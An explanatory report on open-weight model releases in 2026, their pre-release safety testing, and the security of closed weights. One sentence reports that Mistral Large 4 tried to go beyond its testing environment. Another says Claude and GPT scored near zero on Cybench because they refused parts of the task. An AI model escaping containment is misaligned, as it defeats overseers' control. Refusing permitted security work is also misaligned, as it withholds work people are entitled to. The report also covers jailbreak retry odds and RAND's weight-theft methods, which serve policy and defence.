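OpenAI seems to have released no new general-purpose open model in 2026, but Meta returned to open weights that year after a break. On 8 April it launched Muse Spark as a closed product. The model takes text, images, sound and video and answers in text. On 15 October Meta published the weights of a closely related model, Muse Spark Open. This was a little over six months after the closed launch, but Meta apparently built the open model from a version that customers had been using for only ten weeks.

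### Why Meta launched Muse Spark closed

From Llama 2 in 2023 to Llama 4 in April 2025, Meta let anyone download its main language models. The first sign of a change was a July 2025 letter from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. In *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*, Bellan (2025) read the letter as a hint that some of the company's future models would stay closed.

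Muse Spark was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division Meta formed in 2025 to rebuild its AI work. At launch, the public could use it only through the Meta AI app and website. Meta planned to add it to WhatsApp, Instagram and its other products, and offered a private API preview to selected partners. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the limited access made Muse Spark even more restricted than the paid models of Meta's rivals.

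Llama had also become less valuable to Meta. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes the reaction to Llama as middling, and critics had alleged that Llama 4's training data contained answers to benchmark tests. DeepLearning.AI's *Life After Llama* connects Muse Spark with Meta's product ambitions and notes that developers who had built projects on Llama were worried because the new model was closed. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, later said the company generally keeps its most advanced models closed for security and performance reasons.

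Zuckerberg wrote on launch day that the Muse family would include new open-source models. He was describing the family as a whole, so Meta could have kept this promise without making Muse Spark open source.

### From version 1.2 to Muse Spark Open

Meta updated Muse Spark three times before October. Version 1.1, the first that developers could use through the Meta Model API, came out on 9 July, according to the software company Mixpeek. Version 1.2 and a programming tool called Muse Code followed on 5 August, and version 1.3 on 2 September.

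On 10 August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights developed partly from Muse Spark. It also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Meta published them 66 days later, which was slower than it had suggested, but xAI had still not published Grok 3, which was due around February.

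| Model | Launch in 2026 | What happened to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August | Meta apparently added safety training and published the result as Muse Spark Open on 15 October |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Open from the first day |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | Closed |
| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | 12 October | Closed |

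Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, noted that Meta promised to publish version 1.2 only five days after launching it with closed weights. By then Meta had four months of experience with the original Muse Spark but almost none with version 1.2, so it can't have waited to see how people used the new version before deciding to open it. Problems during the following weeks could still have stopped the release.

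Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) does not state which version of Muse Spark the open model was built from. There is good evidence that it was version 1.2. Meta had promised that version in August, and the file name of the announcement's picture includes "muse-spark-1-2-open-weights". Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) also cites a report by the technology site SiliconANGLE that Meta built the open model from version 1.2 and gave it extra safety training for use outside Meta's own services.

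Because of that training, the published weights differ from the ones customers used. Safety training normally leaves most of a model's knowledge and skills in place, so the two versions probably do ordinary work about equally well but refuse different requests. Meta did not describe in its announcement how the training changed the model's answers. Outsiders could compare the two versions' answers but not their weights, because they never had the served weights.

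Strictly, then, the served version of 1.2 is still closed. Its difference from the open version matters to a researcher who wants to reproduce results from the API, but much less to someone worried about misuse, because further fine-tuning can remove the added safety training. For assessing misuse, the most useful figure is the 71 days between the launch of version 1.2 and the release of Muse Spark Open. Counting from the original launch in April gives 190 days, but Meta does not appear to have published the April weights.

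### What Meta tested before the release

Meta said it had evaluated Muse Spark Open under its Superintelligence Scaling Framework, a company policy on the most severe risks, and that the model met the thresholds for release. It described the safeguards as strong across the risk categories it had measured. The text of the announcement includes no scores or risk ratings. Meta put detailed results in the model card, the information page published with the weights on Hugging Face, and promised a full evaluation report soon.

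Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the policy behind the April launch, explains how the company's tests work. It covers chemical and biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control over an AI system. For each, Meta writes scenarios of how a catastrophe could happen and considers both skilled and unskilled attackers, including states. The policy Meta used in October may be a renamed successor to this framework, as Meta had already changed the title once, but its rules may differ.

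Testers then usually examine a version of the model without its safety measures. Meta rates the risk as critical, high, or at most moderate, depending on how much the model would contribute to one of the scenarios. After adding safeguards, it assesses how much risk remains and decides whether to release the model.

The risk that remains after safeguards depends on how people will get access to the model. Suppose a model is rated high risk without safeguards, and Meta's filters and account bans reduce that rating to moderate. Neither safeguard restricts someone who has downloaded the model, so the rating may be high again for a downloaded copy. The same weights can therefore pass the test for a hosted service but fail it for open release.

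Meta therefore could not simply reuse its April results. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged the remaining risk acceptable for using the model within Meta AI, where it controlled the service. The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* commits Meta to updating such a report promptly if changed circumstances materially alter the risk, and gives a move from closed to open release as an example.

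Testing a model without its safety measures gives a reasonable idea of what people could do with a downloaded copy after removing its refusals. It may underestimate what an attacker could do by training the model further in biology or hacking, as OpenAI's researchers did in an experiment with gpt-oss. Meta's framework calls for evaluations that consider how someone might enhance a model's abilities, but the announcement of Muse Spark Open does not mention such an experiment.

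It also does not name anyone outside Meta who checked the results. The earlier framework involves outside experts only "where appropriate", and it lets either the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk approve a release. Wang, who was in charge of building the models, could therefore also approve them. In August Zuckerberg announced that Meta's board would decide whether new models meet safety criteria that the board has approved, according to Reporter.gr's *Πέντε πράγματα που πρέπει να γνωρίζετε για το μανιφέστο του Ζάγκερμπεγκ*. This takes the decision away from the developers but keeps it inside the company. Meta did not mention a board decision when it announced Muse Spark Open.

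Meta also published the weights before the full evaluation report. It released its more advanced Muse Wonder models before their full report too, and promised in *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) to publish a fuller safety report later. The delay matters less for Muse Wonder because Meta could still restrict those models if outside readers found a serious problem in the report.

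### The licence and the hardware

Muse Spark Open is released under Meta's own Muse Model License. Meta describes the commercial terms as limited but says they let many developers use the model for free. Meta does not explain in the announcement who has to pay. Muse Glimmer, the smaller model, has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so Meta kept more control over the more valuable model.

The model has 816 billion weights, which take up 1,632 gigabytes at 16 bits each or 816 gigabytes at 8 bits. Meta advertises that it runs on two of Apple's Mac Studio desktop computers with M5 Ultra chips. Each can have up to 512 gigabytes of memory, so the pair can't hold a 16-bit copy but can hold an 8-bit copy, with about 208 gigabytes left for the calculations.

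Muse Spark Open is a mixture-of-experts model, like Grok-1 and gpt-oss. Arab 48, citing a technical explanation by Hugging Face, reports that each specialised layer has 256 experts and selects eight of them. The model therefore uses only 42 billion weights for each token.

Using only 42 billion of its 816 billion weights for each token makes the model much faster on a desktop computer, because the chip has to read the weights from memory before it can use them. An M5 Ultra reads 1.2 terabytes a second, so two machines that each hold half the layers and take turns can generate at most about 29 tokens a second with 8-bit weights. If the model needed all its weights for every token, the limit would be about 1.5. Apple got more than 36 tokens a second from four linked machines, according to Letem světem Applem's *Meta představila Muse Spark Open* (2026), probably because the machines worked on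 each token at the same time or stored the weights in fewer bits.

Fine-tuning all of Muse Spark Open would take much more equipment than running it. At the usual 16 bytes of memory per weight, it would need about 13,000 gigabytes, or 164 data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes each. Training a small add-on instead needs far less memory, so the model's size would slow down an amateur who wanted to remove its safety training but would not stop a well-equipped group.

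People who can't afford the hardware can use the model through hosting companies, including Together AI, Fireworks AI and Groq. These companies can add their own filters and block customers who misuse the service, but Meta does not control how they do so.

### What Meta kept closed

Three days before opening Muse Spark's weights, Meta launched Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which it calls its most capable models. The Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models* reports that Wonder Full scored 56 and Wonder 52 on the Intelligence Index, a combined performance measure from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than Wonder Full, with 58. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53.

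Muse Spark Open competes at a lower level. Meta calls it the most capable open-weight model from the United States, a comparison that leaves out the strong open models from China. Arab 48, citing SiliconANGLE, reports that in Meta's own tests it scored 76.4 on a programming test, compared with 85 for Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It did better than Kimi K3 on a test of choosing and using software tools.

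Meta also held back Muse Spark 1.3, which was six weeks old when Muse Spark Open came out. It is unclear how much better version 1.3 is than the open model. Muse Wonder is probably further ahead, because Meta describes it as a new step in scaling up its models and has priced it like a leading product. Wonder costs developers \$4 per million input tokens and \$20 per million output tokens, the same as Claude Opus 5.5. Wonder Full is available only to Muse Code subscribers. By opening a weaker model, Meta could win back some developers without giving away the model it most wanted to sell.

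### Reasons for reopening, and the objections

Competition from China was one reason for the change. By August 2026, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot had released capable open models cheap enough to push American companies to lower their prices, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026). In an essay that month, Zuckerberg called for American open models to be the best in the world and asked the US government to remove obstacles to them. Fortune (2026) described the essay as part of a coordinated media campaign. Patience also saw a commercial purpose, interpreting Meta's open models as a way to reach people through hardware that the company does not control.

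Zuckerberg also wanted to influence how the government reviews new models. In June, President Trump had ordered a voluntary review process, with reviews planned to take 30 days. Zuckerberg objected that this was a long time in such a fast-moving field and proposed that companies instead share unfinished versions with the government during training. Earlier access could give the government more time to find problems, but a 30-day review need not have delayed Muse Spark Open. Meta took 66 days to publish the weights after promising them, so a review could have fitted into that time.

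TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* links the release to the EU's AI Act, which exempts some open-source models from documentation duties. The exemption was probably a minor incentive at most, because it does not cover models that pose systemic risks, and the commercial limits in Meta's licence may disqualify Muse Spark Open anyway.

Many objections to publishing a powerful model concern the misuse of private copies. Meta acknowledges that open weights need separate consideration, and points to its extra safety training and release thresholds. In his August essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argues more broadly that concentrating advanced AI in a few institutions is more dangerous than distributing it widely, and he calls a balance of power the foundation of safety. But his argument concerns who controls the strongest systems,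 so it gives limited support to releasing a model well behind them.

The release also helps the Chinese developers whom Meta wants to beat. Wang expects them to use Muse Spark Open and sees that as a benefit, because he wants the United States to remain the centre of open AI development. Whether the release has that effect depends partly on how good the model is, and developers in China already have Kimi K3.

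TechCentral.ie says Meta's decision to keep Muse Wonder closed conflicts with Zuckerberg's suggestion on a podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. Wang answers that Meta will continue to offer good open alternatives while withholding its most advanced technology for security and performance reasons. If security is a real reason, Meta agrees with OpenAI and Anthropic that some models are too risky to publish, and disagrees mainly about which ones.

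## Models opened on an announced date: AlphaFold 3, Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4

Meta gave only a rough date for opening Muse Spark 1.2. Other developers have given more definite dates and largely kept to them. In 2026, Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, and Mistral each launched a large language model as a paid service and announced at launch when they would release the weights. Both models were closed for less than a month. Google DeepMind had made a similar promise about its biology model AlphaFold 3 in 2024, but only after scientists protested.

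| Model | First outside use | Promised date for the weights | Weights available | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 8 May 2024 | Within six months | 11 November 2024, for approved academics only | 187 days |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | By 27 July | 27 July 2026 | 11 days |
| Mistral Large 4 | 6 October 2026 | By the end of October | 29 October 2026, in an improved version | 23 days |
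| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | By 4 November | 4 November 2026 | 12 days |

### AlphaFold 3: a promise made under pressure

AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and how they fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that designs drugs, and they described it in the journal Nature in May 2024. Scientists could use the model for non-commercial work through a website, but the developers did not publish its code or weights.

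The website also restricted which small molecules users could combine with a protein. Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open* explains that this kept scientists from predicting how a protein would behave in the presence of a potential drug, which is one of the most valuable uses of such a model.

Nature defended publishing the paper without code. According to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024), the journal said it considers biosecurity when deciding what authors must share, and can accept pseudocode instead of code. Pseudocode describes an algorithm step by step, but a computer can't run it. Ten scientists complained in a letter to the editors that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months. ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* reports that more than 1,000 people had signed the letter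 by 28 May.

DeepMind changed its position within a week of publication. Two senior figures, Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind and Max Jaderberg of Isomorphic Labs, announced on X that they were working on releasing the model, "(incl weights) for academic use", within six months (quoted in GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*). The ASBMB article welcomed this but pointed out that a post on X was not binding. DeepMind kept its word and released the model on 11 November, according to an update to Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* (2024).

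Google restricted access to the weights, although headlines called this an open-source release. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind open sources AlphaFold 3* reports that anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but academics had to ask Google for the weights. Each approved academic then held a full copy, as LLaMA's first recipients did. Google does not appear to have dropped the application process, so AlphaFold 3's closed period has not ended, even though DeepMind delivered what it had promised.

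By September 2024 the Chinese company Baidu and the American start-up Chai Discovery had each released a model based on the published description of AlphaFold 3, so the letter's estimate of months of work was about right. These models used their own weights, not DeepMind's, but they gave researchers something similar to run about two months before the official release.

DeepMind originally said that a website struck the right balance between access for research and the company's commercial ambitions. The limit on drug-like molecules and the academic-only condition on the weights both fit that explanation. Biosecurity was probably a smaller reason for the delay. John Jumper, one of the paper's senior authors, said the developers had consulted more than 50 experts on biosecurity, bioethics and AI safety before publication and had concluded that the benefits far outweighed the added risk. DeepMind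 may also have needed some of the six months to prepare the code for outsiders, but that is an inference.

### Kimi K3: eleven days on Moonshot's servers

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its website, apps and API on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* quotes the promise from the launch post on X and the company's technical blog. A Hugging Face page for the unreleased model counted down to that date and, with about two days left, listed 230 people waiting. Willison (2026) confirmed in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* on 27 July that the weights were out.

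Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, more than three times as many as Muse Spark Open, and uses 104 billion of them for each token. The download is 1.56 terabytes, which is small for a model of this size because Moonshot stores most of the weights at 4 bits each, in blocks of 32 that share a scale. If each scale takes 8 bits, the average is 4.25 bits per weight, and 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1.49 terabytes (2.8 × 4.25 / 8). The parts that Moonshot left uncompressed account for the rest.

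Moonshot trained the model for this precision using quantisation-aware training, which rounds the weights during training so that the model learns to give good answers despite the rounding errors. People who downloaded Kimi K3 therefore did not get a degraded copy, unlike those who downloaded miqu. Moonshot does not appear to have changed the model during the 11 days, so the published weights are probably the ones it had been serving.

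Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 linked processors, so most users need a hosting company. The licence is strictest for these companies. A company that sells access to models must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have combined revenue of more than \$20 million over any 12 consecutive months. The limit applies to total revenue, not just revenue from Kimi K3, so every large cloud provider exceeds it.

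Willison found seven providers already offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, most at the same price as Moonshot. Setting up a model this large in a few hours is hard, so some providers may have received the weights early. If so, Moonshot briefly had gated recipients of the weights as well as API customers.

Moonshot does not seem to have explained why it waited 11 days, but the most likely reason is engineering. It published the weights with a technical report and three pieces of software, named as MoonEP, FlashKDA and AgentEnv in Lv's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), the software includes fast code for the model's new design and a library that helps processors share the work of its many experts. Without tools like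 these, outsiders would have struggled to run the model efficiently.

Revenue may have been another reason, since for 11 days anyone who wanted Kimi K3 had to get it from Moonshot. But Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch because it had run out of computing capacity. A longer closed period would therefore have brought in less money than the demand suggested, while publication let other companies serve some of that demand on their processors.

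Moonshot repeated the plan with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an upgraded version that it launched on 23 October. The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro* reported the next day that the weights were due by 4 November, and Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* confirms that Moonshot released them on that date, 12 days after the launch. In the company's own tests, the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which measures programming work at a command line. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, one of the best closed models at this kind of work, scored 66.4%.

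Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training, a precaution that does not depend on hosting and so applies to every downloaded copy. The precaution is modest, since the finished model still solved 81% of the problems in a difficult security test, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version. Someone could try to restore the missing skill by fine-tuning, though a model this large would need even more equipment than Muse Spark Open.

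### Mistral Large 4: three more weeks of training

On 6 October 2026 Mistral put a preview of Mistral Large 4 on its API. The model, which the company nicknamed "Le Chonk", has about a trillion weights. Mistral promised in its announcement to release the weights by the end of the month, while several news reports gave the date as 27 October. According to News.at, Mistral released the weights on 29 October.

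When Mistral put the preview of Large 4 online, it was still training the model with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by being rewarded for good answers. Mistral published the improved version after about three more weeks of training. Strictly speaking, that version was open from its first day, and the preview is still closed.

The extra training changed some abilities much more than others. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 28% to 41%. Mistral's release post claims large gains in defensive cybersecurity, but the published scores give little support for that. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* gives the preview's score on Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index as 50, and the released version scored 51. On one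 part of that index, which involves finding, reproducing and repairing flaws in real software, the score fell from 82% to 79%.

Of the developers discussed here, Mistral best explained the interval between its preview and the release of the weights. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reported that the weights would follow once security tests were complete. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* describes how Mistral monitored the preview and automatically blocked malicious requests, while cybersecurity companies and state authorities used a second, private API. They tested a version with fewer restrictions, according to Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe’s AI ambitions*. This was sensible because people would soon be able to download and alter the model.

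Mistral also added two shorter reasoning modes, because early testers wanted more control over how long the model reasoned before answering. The company halved the price for the first two weeks (Mistral, 2026), so the preview was probably meant less to earn revenue than to get many people to try the model before it was finished.

Testing overlapped with training, which weakened this plan. Mistral kept training the model for about 21 of the 23 days in the interval. Unless its partners also received later versions, they had at most a few days with the final one. Their cybersecurity findings may still apply, since the model's overall score on the Cyber Index hardly changed. But the model had become much better at completing long programming tasks by itself, which could also help an attacker.

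### Refusals, and the attacks they may not stop

Mistral reports that the released model refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, up from 95% for the preview. The figure is an average over the cyber-related prompts in JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm, three public tests of whether models resist harmful requests. When Mistral ran the same prompts on other open models, Kimi K3 refused 94%, Z.AI's GLM-5.3 87%, Google's Gemma 4 31B 84% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 51%.

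The remaining 3.4% matters because people can try again. If every reworded request had an independent 3.4% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.966^20). With the preview's 5%, the figure would be 64%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse similar ones. But a skilled person learns from each refusal, and anyone with a private copy can make unlimited attempts without risking an account ban.

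A high refusal rate on openly malicious requests also does not account for people who present an attack as defensive work. Mistral sells the model partly on its willingness to do defensive work. The model solved 93% of Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from security competitions. Mistral says that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused parts of the task. This willingness is useful to security staff, who often need to exploit a flaw to prove it is real. An attacker can make the same request, and the model cannot reliably check who owns the target.

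Arab 48 reports that Mistral accepts in its risk assessment that Large 4 could help some users carry out real cyberattacks, and says it has adjusted the safeguards to reduce misuse. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Reuters that once the model is out, "it’s impossible to contain access" (CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*). He also regards this as a benefit, because nobody can cut off a customer who has the weights. He had earlier said that the model tried to go beyond its testing environment and that Mistral expected this and prevented it, but anyone who runs a downloaded copy has to provide that containment themselves.

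Mistral also warns that anyone hosting the model must add their own protections, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). The company continues to adjust its own safeguards based on live monitoring.

Only selected partners, including the security company Orange Cyberdefense, can use a specialised version of Mistral's model that is better at tasks such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). Mistral vets these partners but not the people who download the public version. The partners' contracts limit them to systems that they own or have explicit permission to test.

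### Whether a few weeks can reveal misuse

A closed first stage lets a developer watch what people do with a model before it gives up control. How much it can learn depends on how often serious misuse happens and how long it takes to notice. Suppose that serious misuse occurs at random, on average once every 60 days, and that the developer needs 14 days to notice each case. If the closed stage lasts T days and T is longer than 14, the chance of discovering at least one case before the weights come out is

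P = 1 − e^(−(T − 14) / 60)

where e is about 2.718. For Mistral's 23 days this gives 14%, and for a closed stage of six months it gives 94%. For Kimi K3's 11 days the chance is zero, because any misuse would come to light after publication. The rates are invented, and a popular model would attract more misuse than an obscure one. A developer may also notice a crude attempt within minutes. But investigators often need weeks to connect a fraud or a break-in with a particular account, and by then both Kimi models had been published.

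An uneventful API preview is weak evidence that a model is safe to publish, and announcing the release date beforehand makes it weaker. Someone planning a serious attack who knows that the weights will be out in 11 days has a good reason to wait for a private copy, so the people a developer most needs to observe are the least likely to use the API.

This is less of a problem for deliberate testing, because testers can start on the first day and look for specific dangers. Three weeks is enough for specialists to run many cybersecurity tests, but probably not enough to measure whether a model helps beginners do something dangerous in a laboratory, because researchers have to recruit participants and give them time to work.

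### What a developer could do with bad news

If monitoring or testing found a serious problem, the simplest response would be to delay releasing the weights. The developer could then retrain the model, remove a dangerous ability (as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro), or offer the weights only to approved recipients. It could also cancel the release, since a promise in a launch post is hard to enforce, as xAI's long delay with Grok 3 shows.

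Postponing a release has some drawbacks. Customers may have planned around the date, hosting companies may have reserved processors, and a public countdown makes any delay obvious. These drawbacks would not stop a determined developer, however. OpenAI postponed its first gpt-oss models twice, and Mistral's two-day delay attracted little notice.

A greater obstacle is that the developer must decide which findings are bad enough to stop a release it has already announced. Mistral made its release depend on completing security tests, which is better than an unconditional date, but a model can complete the tests without passing them. Mistral does not appear to have said beforehand which result would stop the release. A developer could make a firmer promise by naming that result as well as the date, and by keeping the final version on the API for several weeks after training ended. Outside testers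 could then examine the same weights that the public was about to receive.

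## Closed models whose weights have not come out

Mistral and Moonshot kept their newest models closed for only a few weeks, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept their leading models closed for years. As of early December 2026, the weights of GPT-3, GPT-4, all Claude models and the main Gemini models do not appear to be available for public download.

### The models still closed

| Model | Developer | First offered | Time closed by 4 December 2026 |
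|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | June 2020 | 6.5 years |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 3.7 years |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | July 2023 | 3.4 years |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Google | December 2023 | 3.0 years |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | 2.6 years |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 2.5 years |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | March 2025 | 1.7 years |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 1.3 years |
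| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | 0.5 years |

Shivam's *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* gives most versions of GPT and Claude as examples of closed models, and CBS News also describes Claude as closed. Better evidence that their weights have not come out is that a public copy would be hard to miss. Journalists reported the LLaMA and miqu leaks within about a week, and far more people would want GPT-4 or Claude. Anyone who downloaded a supposed copy could also check it by comparing its answers with the API's. A leak of GPT-3 would attract less attention today, so the evidence for that model is slightly weaker.

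Google and OpenAI do publish some weights, but Gemma and gpt-oss are separate models that the companies made for open release.

### A rate estimated from no leaks

No leading model's weights have become public, but the rate at which this happens can still be estimated, because a long period without a leak or release makes a high rate unlikely. Epoch AI, a research organisation, scores models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Its 2026 table marks 23 models that set a record when they came out, either among reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) or among other models. OpenAI made 14 of them, Google five and Anthropic four.

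By 4 December 2026, GPT-4 had stayed closed for 3.7 years after its release, and Claude Fable 5 for half a year. The total for all 23 models is about 40 model-years, including time after a company retired a model, since a stored copy can still leak.

Suppose that each model has the same constant chance of becoming public, at a rate of λ per year. The probability that none does so in T model-years is

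P(none) = e^(−λT)

The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no cases satisfies e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = 3.0 / T, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 40 model-years, the upper limit is 3 / 40, or about 7.5% a year.

The highest rate that fits the record reasonably well is 7.5% a year. The most likely rate is lower, and the true rate could be close to zero. But 7.5% a year would not be very reassuring, because 31% of models would become public within five years (1 − e^(−0.075 × 5)).

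The limit also depends on which models count. Five of the 23 set a record only among models without reasoning, at a time when a reasoning model already scored higher. Without those five, there are 18 models and about 30 model-years, and the limit rises to 10% a year.

### Why the limit is weak

The calculation treats every model as a separate chance for a leak, although only three companies made them. Someone who broke into OpenAI's storage might take several models at once. If one break-in would expose all of a company's models, it makes more sense to count companies. Counting from each company's first model among the 23 gives about 8.7 company-years. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of about 0.35 break-ins per company a year, more than four times the per-model limit. Treating the models as independent understates the risk, though counting companies probably overstates it, because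 a company can store its models separately.

The rate is also unlikely to be constant. Models released in 2026 contribute less than three of the 40 model-years, so the record mostly covers older models that were less useful to a thief. Attackers' tools have also improved. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find such flaws by itself. Defenders can use the same models to repair their systems, but both sides are changing so quickly that past success in defence is a poor guide to the future.

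Stolen weights now lose their value sooner. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 led its Capabilities Index for about a year, while the second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months. If a thief needs several months to put a stolen model to use, better ones may already be on sale by then.

The formula fits deliberate release even less well than it fits theft. Executives decide whether to publish weights, and they can reverse that decision for all their models at once. Meta went from open to closed and partly back again within seven months of 2026. No one could have predicted a similar decision at Google or OpenAI from the 40 model-years.

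### Thefts that nobody announces

The 7.5% limit applies to weights becoming public, not to theft, because a thief may keep the weights secret. A government that stole a model to gain an advantage would have good reason not to share it.

The lack of confirmed thefts in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is weak evidence that none has happened. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND reports that many national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never been made public. RAND also notes that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. A company that discovers a theft may prefer not to disclose it unless the law requires it to.

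A lack of reports is much stronger evidence against a public leak than against a secret theft. Suppose, as an invented example, that someone starts out believing there is a 30% chance that a state has stolen a leading model, and that 90% of such thefts stay secret. Hearing of no theft should lower the estimate only to about 28% (0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7)). If the question is instead whether the weights are on a public website, and only 1% of such leaks would go unnoticed, hearing of no leak should lower the estimate from 30% to about 0.4%.

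A secret theft of a model's weights would not end its closed period, because the public still couldn't download them. The theft would matter for safety, though, since the thief could do anything with the model that people can do with open-weight models.

### What protects the weights

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. They identified 38 methods of stealing weights and sorted them into nine categories:

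- running unauthorised code on the company's machines
- using stolen or guessed credentials
- defeating the system that controls access
- finding a way around the main defences, such as a less secure copy
- methods specific to AI, including copying a model through its answers
- intercepting data or reaching isolated networks
- entering buildings or tampering with equipment
- attacking suppliers
- recruiting, bribing or threatening people

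Most of these attack methods would work against any company with valuable files, and attackers have used the vast majority in real operations. RAND's experts agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

A company has to defend against all nine categories, because each can give an attacker a separate way in. If each had an independent 1% chance of leading to a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 8.6%. Eliminating the risk in one category would lower the total only to 7.7%.

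RAND defines five security levels by the attackers that a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate-effort attacks | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of every copy |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying difficult |
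| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights not in use, independently secured hardware |

RAND also calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that an attacker who defeats one still faces the others.

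Limits on outgoing data rely on a model being much larger than its answers. Suppose a group of servers holds a one-terabyte model and produces 10,000 tokens a second. At about four bytes per token, it needs to send out only 40 kilobytes a second. If the hardware allows no more than that, copying the model would take about 290 days, even if the attacker used the entire allowance. Anthropic announced limits on outgoing traffic as part of its stronger security measures in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4.

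Some of RAND's experts considered this measure extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it would be ineffective and would disrupt legitimate work. Some experts wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access to the weights, but others thought such a low limit was unnecessary or impractical.

Commercial use makes these protections harder to apply. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that companies train models on fairly uniform, tightly controlled machines but serve them from many places, including rented processors and shared data centres. The weights stay the same while the model answers millions of requests, so an attacker has a long time to look for a weakness. The provider also needs many working copies of the model, and the processors that run each copy must be able to read it.

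### How secure the leading companies are

Outsiders can't establish which of RAND's levels any leading company has reached. In *Security*, a talk about data centres and closed weights published by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, the speaker says nobody states this publicly. The speaker also says researchers at AI companies sometimes still store weights on their own hardware and laptops, but doesn't name a company and expects the practice to become rarer. RAND's SL2 requires companies to keep weights only on servers, so a company that allowed the practice would fall short of SL2 even if its data centres were very secure.

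Some developers have publicly committed to protecting their weights against cybercrime groups and insiders (roughly SL3), according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Others have made no public security commitments. Outsiders can hold a company to a public commitment, but the commitment isn't evidence that the defences work.

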